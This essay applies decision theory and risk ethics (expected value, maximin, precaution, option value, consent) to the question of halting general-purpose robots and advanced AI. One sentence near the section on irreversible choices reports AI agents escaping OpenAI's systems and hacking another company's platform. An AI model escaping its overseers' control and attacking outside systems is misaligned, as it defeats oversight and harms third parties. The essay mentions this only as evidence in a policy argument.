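A halt is worthwhile if the fall in the chance of disaster, multiplied by the harm the disaster would do, is greater than the benefits people give up while they wait. Suppose robots would save 1,000 lives a year, a disaster would kill a million people, and the halt would last five years. Robots would have saved 5,000 lives in that time, so the halt has to cut the chance of disaster by more than half a percentage point (5,000 ÷ 1,000,000). These figures are only illustrative.

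| Change to the example | Cut in the chance of disaster that the halt must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 percentage points |
| Robots bring two units a year | 1 point |
| The halt lasts ten years | 1 point |
| The disaster costs 100 units | 5 points |
| The disaster costs 10,000 units | 0.05 points |

People who study the benefits of robots might disagree by a factor of two or five, but disagreements about disasters are far larger. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) notes that in one survey of experts and forecasters on the worst risks from AI, the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by a factor of about 100. If opinions about robots vary as much, one person might put the chance of disaster at 10% and another at 0.1%. Suppose a halt costs five units of benefit, and removing a 0.1% chance of disaster saves one. The first person should support the halt if it removes more than a twentieth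 of the danger, while the second should reject it even if it removes all of it. Better figures on care homes or construction deaths would do little to settle their disagreement.

The example also assumes steady benefits, which favors a halt. Robots would probably do very little at first and become more useful each year, and a halt would delay that whole process. If the benefits eventually level off at ten units a year, a five-year delay would lose 50 units in the long run, unless robots catch up afterwards because other technology kept improving during the halt.

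A temporary halt makes sense only if people use the time to reduce the danger or to learn how large it is. If the danger is constant, the calculation supports either a permanent halt or none. For example, if large fleets of robots carry a constant 0.2% chance of disaster each year, the expected loss is two units a year and the benefit is one, so the robots aren't worth having, and they still won't be in five years if nothing else changes. If the yearly chance is 0.05%, the robots are worth having now and the delay is a waste.

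Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this problem for a company developing advanced AI. A regulator promises to keep the monthly danger under a ceiling and to delay no stage of progress by more than a year. In the main example, safety research has to make the final model 57 times less dangerous. That would take 17 months even with all the company's computing power, and the company has at most 30. If safety research is only half as productive as the example assumes, no plan can keep both promises. The figures come from forecasters' judgments, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

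Nobody has measured it for robots either. Engineers could use a halt to test whether robots refuse unlawful orders. But the political danger also calls for laws about who may control a large fleet, and a legislature can easily go five years without writing any.

### Waiting has victims too

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that a decision about advanced AI has to count the harm of waiting, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The average person alive today has about 40 years left without superintelligence, but with it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On these figures, launching it raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone, *x*, is below 97%, because (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is then greater than 40.

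This result depends on an enormous benefit, and general-purpose robots don't offer a comparable one. If robots gave the average person one extra healthy year, the same formula would allow a risk of only 2.4% (1 − 40/41). If they mainly saved people from dull work, it would allow less. The formula also counts only people who are already alive. In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted for online discussion, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says other important factors would affect the best timing.

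A later part of the paper, where Bostrom lets safety improve over time, is more useful for thinking about robots. Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch, because fast progress makes a short wait sufficient and slow progress makes a long wait nearly pointless. The longest waits make sense when progress is moderate. Someone who thinks that no law could ever restrain the owner of a million robots therefore has little reason to ask for a five-year halt, rather than a permanent halt or none.

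### When nobody knows the odds

All these sums depend on a probability, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of a dictatorship that relies on robots. Even with one, there would still be a problem, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). If compulsory seat belts reduce a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will die each year, because luck evens out over many accidents. It doesn't even out over a single event, and a society that loses everything on its first press of the button can't make up the loss on later presses. If it keeps pressing buttons with a 5% chance of ruin, it will more likely than not be ruined by the fourteenth. Hansson concludes that maximising expected value isn't rationally required in a one-off case. That removes one argument for the method, but anyone who abandons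 it needs another rule.

The best-known candidate is the precautionary principle, roughly "better safe than sorry". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out many versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak one, under which governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. The weak version justifies rules such as compulsory security updates for robots, even though nobody has yet hijacked a fleet to hurt people. It doesn't justify a halt unless the halt is cost-effective, which has to be judged using the sums above.

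Some philosophers turn precaution into an exact rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The table applies it to the five-year halt. Someone who applies the rule to only the first two possibilities would choose the halt, even if the chance of disaster were one in a billion, because losing five units is better than losing 1,000.

| | The danger is real and a halt removes it | There is no danger | A halt lets a hostile state dominate with robots |
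|---|---|---|---|
| Halt for five years | −5 | −5 | −1,005 |
| Continue | −1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Under the rule, the last possibility reverses the choice, however improbable it is, because the worst result of halting is now slightly worse than the worst result of continuing. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) discusses the more general objection that a precaution might itself lead to catastrophe.

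The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tries to rescue maximin by limiting when people may use it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sets four conditions, and robots meet them unevenly:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence. This is true of a robot dictatorship.
- People care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees. This may be true of someone who wants a robot to fold towels, but not of someone who can't get out of bed without help.
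- The other options could lead to outcomes that nobody could accept. Permanent tyranny is one.
- The outcomes are realistic. Supporters and opponents of a halt disagree about exactly this.

Gardiner's version supports a ban on factories where robots build robots more strongly than a ban on care robots, because hardly anyone yet depends on what such factories would make.

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues that strong precaution fails more completely, because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. By strong precaution he means a rule that demands regulation whenever a risk to health, safety or the environment is possible, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and slow approval of new drugs protects some patients while others die waiting. A halt to robots would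 keep people in dangerous work on roofs and in forests. Regulation may also cause deaths by making people poorer. Sunstein cites estimates of one death for every $7 million to $50 million spent, but notes that researchers dispute the link.

Defenders of precaution reply that hardly anyone proposes a rule triggered by any possible harm. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. They also appeal to history. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises work by Daniel Steel, who found that governments had repeatedly responded too late to dangers such as asbestos, whereas the supposed overreactions, such as a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin, were mostly minor and easy to reverse. That record is a good argument for warning labels and safety tests, but a worldwide halt to an entire technology would be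 a much bigger step than any of those overreactions.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* offers a way to tell what kind of caution someone has. It distinguishes pessimism about unknown probabilities from a tendency to give extra weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. Someone who is only pessimistic about the probabilities should relax if good evidence shows that a robot coup is very unlikely, but someone who gives bad outcomes extra weight may still refuse the gamble without being mistaken about the facts.

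### Choices that nobody can undo

A society that waits can still build robots later, but it may be unable to go back once it has rebuilt its farms, ports and police around them. Economists can put a value on keeping the choice open. An OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible decision. It traces the idea to two papers from 1974, one of them Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Delay has this value only if the outcome is uncertain and waiting offers a chance to learn more.

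Suppose robots have a 99% chance of bringing 100 units of benefit over a century and a 1% chance of causing the 1,000-unit disaster with no benefits. Going ahead now has an expected value of 89 units (99 − 10). Waiting five years reduces the benefits to 95 units.

- If people learn during the wait whether the danger is real, they build the robots only if it isn't. The expected value is about 94 units, so waiting is better.
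- If they learn nothing and then go ahead anyway, it is about 84 units, so waiting is worse.
- If they have an even chance of discovering a real danger, it is about 89 units, the same as going ahead now.

In this example, then, the wait is worthwhile only if it has roughly an even chance or better of revealing a danger that exists.

A halt would probably not teach people that much. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing. Security researchers could find flaws in existing robots during a halt. But nobody can discover how many human staff a robot police unit needs, or whether displaced builders find other work, without letting some robots operate, so a complete halt would prevent observations that could settle the argument. Koh and Sanguanmoo favour an adaptive speed limit, which restrains a technology now so that a regulator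 can still stop it if later evidence is bad. For robots, this might mean allowing research and small trials but capping the size of fleets, and raising the cap only as results come in.

A 2023 open letter asked for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems, and said that developers should build such systems only once people were confident that the effects would be positive. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the letter's caution now seemed premature, because stronger systems had done no significant harm and had taught people a great deal. The next month, AI agents escaped from OpenAI's systems and hacked another company's platform. A technology's record so far is weak evidence about a disaster that becomes possible only at a later stage. For robots, that stage requires fleets far larger than any that exist.

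A halt can also have irreversible effects. The OECD guide notes that a policy's costs may be impossible to recover, for example when it requires equipment that has only one use. A halt might break up research teams that took years to assemble, and workers might die in falls from roofs while doing jobs that robots could have taken over. Keeping options open is a reason for a halt only if the options it preserves are worth more than the ones it closes.

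### Who gains and who bears the risk

If each person's loss is equal, a 5% chance that everyone is ruined has the same expected value as a certainty that one person in twenty is. Most people would see a moral difference between the two, and would also want to know who the one in twenty were.

Hansson gives the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10. Yet a reasonable manager might refuse to sacrifice one person this way, and the expected-value calculation doesn't account for any claim the repairman himself may have against being sacrificed.

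A halt would also affect some people more than others. An 85-year-old who needs help washing might gain a great deal from a robot next year and probably wouldn't live to see a slow loss of political rights. A five-year halt could deprive that person of the whole benefit. A child has decades to enjoy robots but could also suffer for decades under whoever controls them. Bostrom likewise observes that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want superintelligence soon. Comfortable people would lose less by waiting, and they are probably over-represented among those who debate the question.

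Hansson starts from a right not to have others expose you to risk, then asks when that right can be overridden. Weighing total benefits against total risks isn't enough, because one person's profit could then justify endangering someone else. Requiring every risk to benefit each person exposed to it would forbid driving. He concludes that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of a wider exchange of risks and benefits that leaves that person better off and shares the gains fairly. For example, drivers endanger one another, but they can all use the roads. Someone who lives near a factory bears its pollution but uses goods from factories near other people.

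Under this rule, robot companies would have to do more than list benefits: they would have to show that a warehouse worker who loses bargaining power gets a fair share of what the robots produce, perhaps through lower prices or public services funded by a tax on fleets. A weakness of the rule is that a fair system depends on people being able to insist on their share, and according to the political argument, robots would take that ability away. A government could promise every citizen a generous payment and stop paying once it no longer needed them.

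### Consent, and what people have to know first

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the people who would bear a risk should decide whether to take it. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Sensible passengers would decline, and a driver who jumped without asking would wrong them even if the car landed safely. Most large technological risks are taken without asking the people exposed to them. Shrader-Frechette (1998) observes in *Risk* that people tend to choose individual risks, such as a fatty diet, while others impose societal ones on them.

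If everyone had to consent to every risk, the result would be what Hansson calls a "society of stalemates". One resident could stop all driving in a town, and another could stop the first from heating a house with coal. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom's paper, Häggström accepts that requiring unanimous consent to superintelligence would amount to a ban. He asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent at all.

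The same standard would be too strict for a single care robot, since the main people at risk are the man it lifts and his family, and they can decide for themselves whether to accept the risk. It is much better suited to a fleet large enough to replace an army, because the danger would extend to people who never bought a robot. But a majority can vote to put a minority in danger. If most people would own shares in the fleets and a few would live under robot patrols, a referendum alone wouldn't make the arrangement fair.

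Some philosophers ask what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. The entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this doesn't resolve the disagreement between maximin and maximising expected value. John Rawls thought that such people, who wouldn't know the odds either, would choose the society whose worst position is best, which is maximin. John Harsanyi gave each of them an equal chance of being anyone, so they would maximise expected value.

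People can consent to a risk only if they know about it. A taxi passenger who can't see that the bridge ahead is rising hasn't agreed to jump it, whatever they said when they got in. The Wingspread version of the precautionary principle requires an "open, informed and democratic" process that includes the people who might be harmed. A company that hides its robots' abilities or accident records can't claim that customers accepted the risk, and a government that hides the size of its robot police can't claim that voters did.

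To consent to a robot fleet, the public needs to know what the robots can do, how often they fail, and who can give them orders. This doesn't require openness about everything. People can judge the fleet without its model weights, just as passengers don't need to know how the engine works to refuse to jump a bridge.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that citizens already let elected representatives examine military secrets for them. That could work for robots if the representatives saw the evidence and could stop a project, but they may not get the chance. The US government hid the Manhattan Project from Congress. Permission also has to be renewed when the robots gain new abilities. A town that agreed to fifty delivery robots hasn't agreed to what those robots can do after their owner installs a better model.
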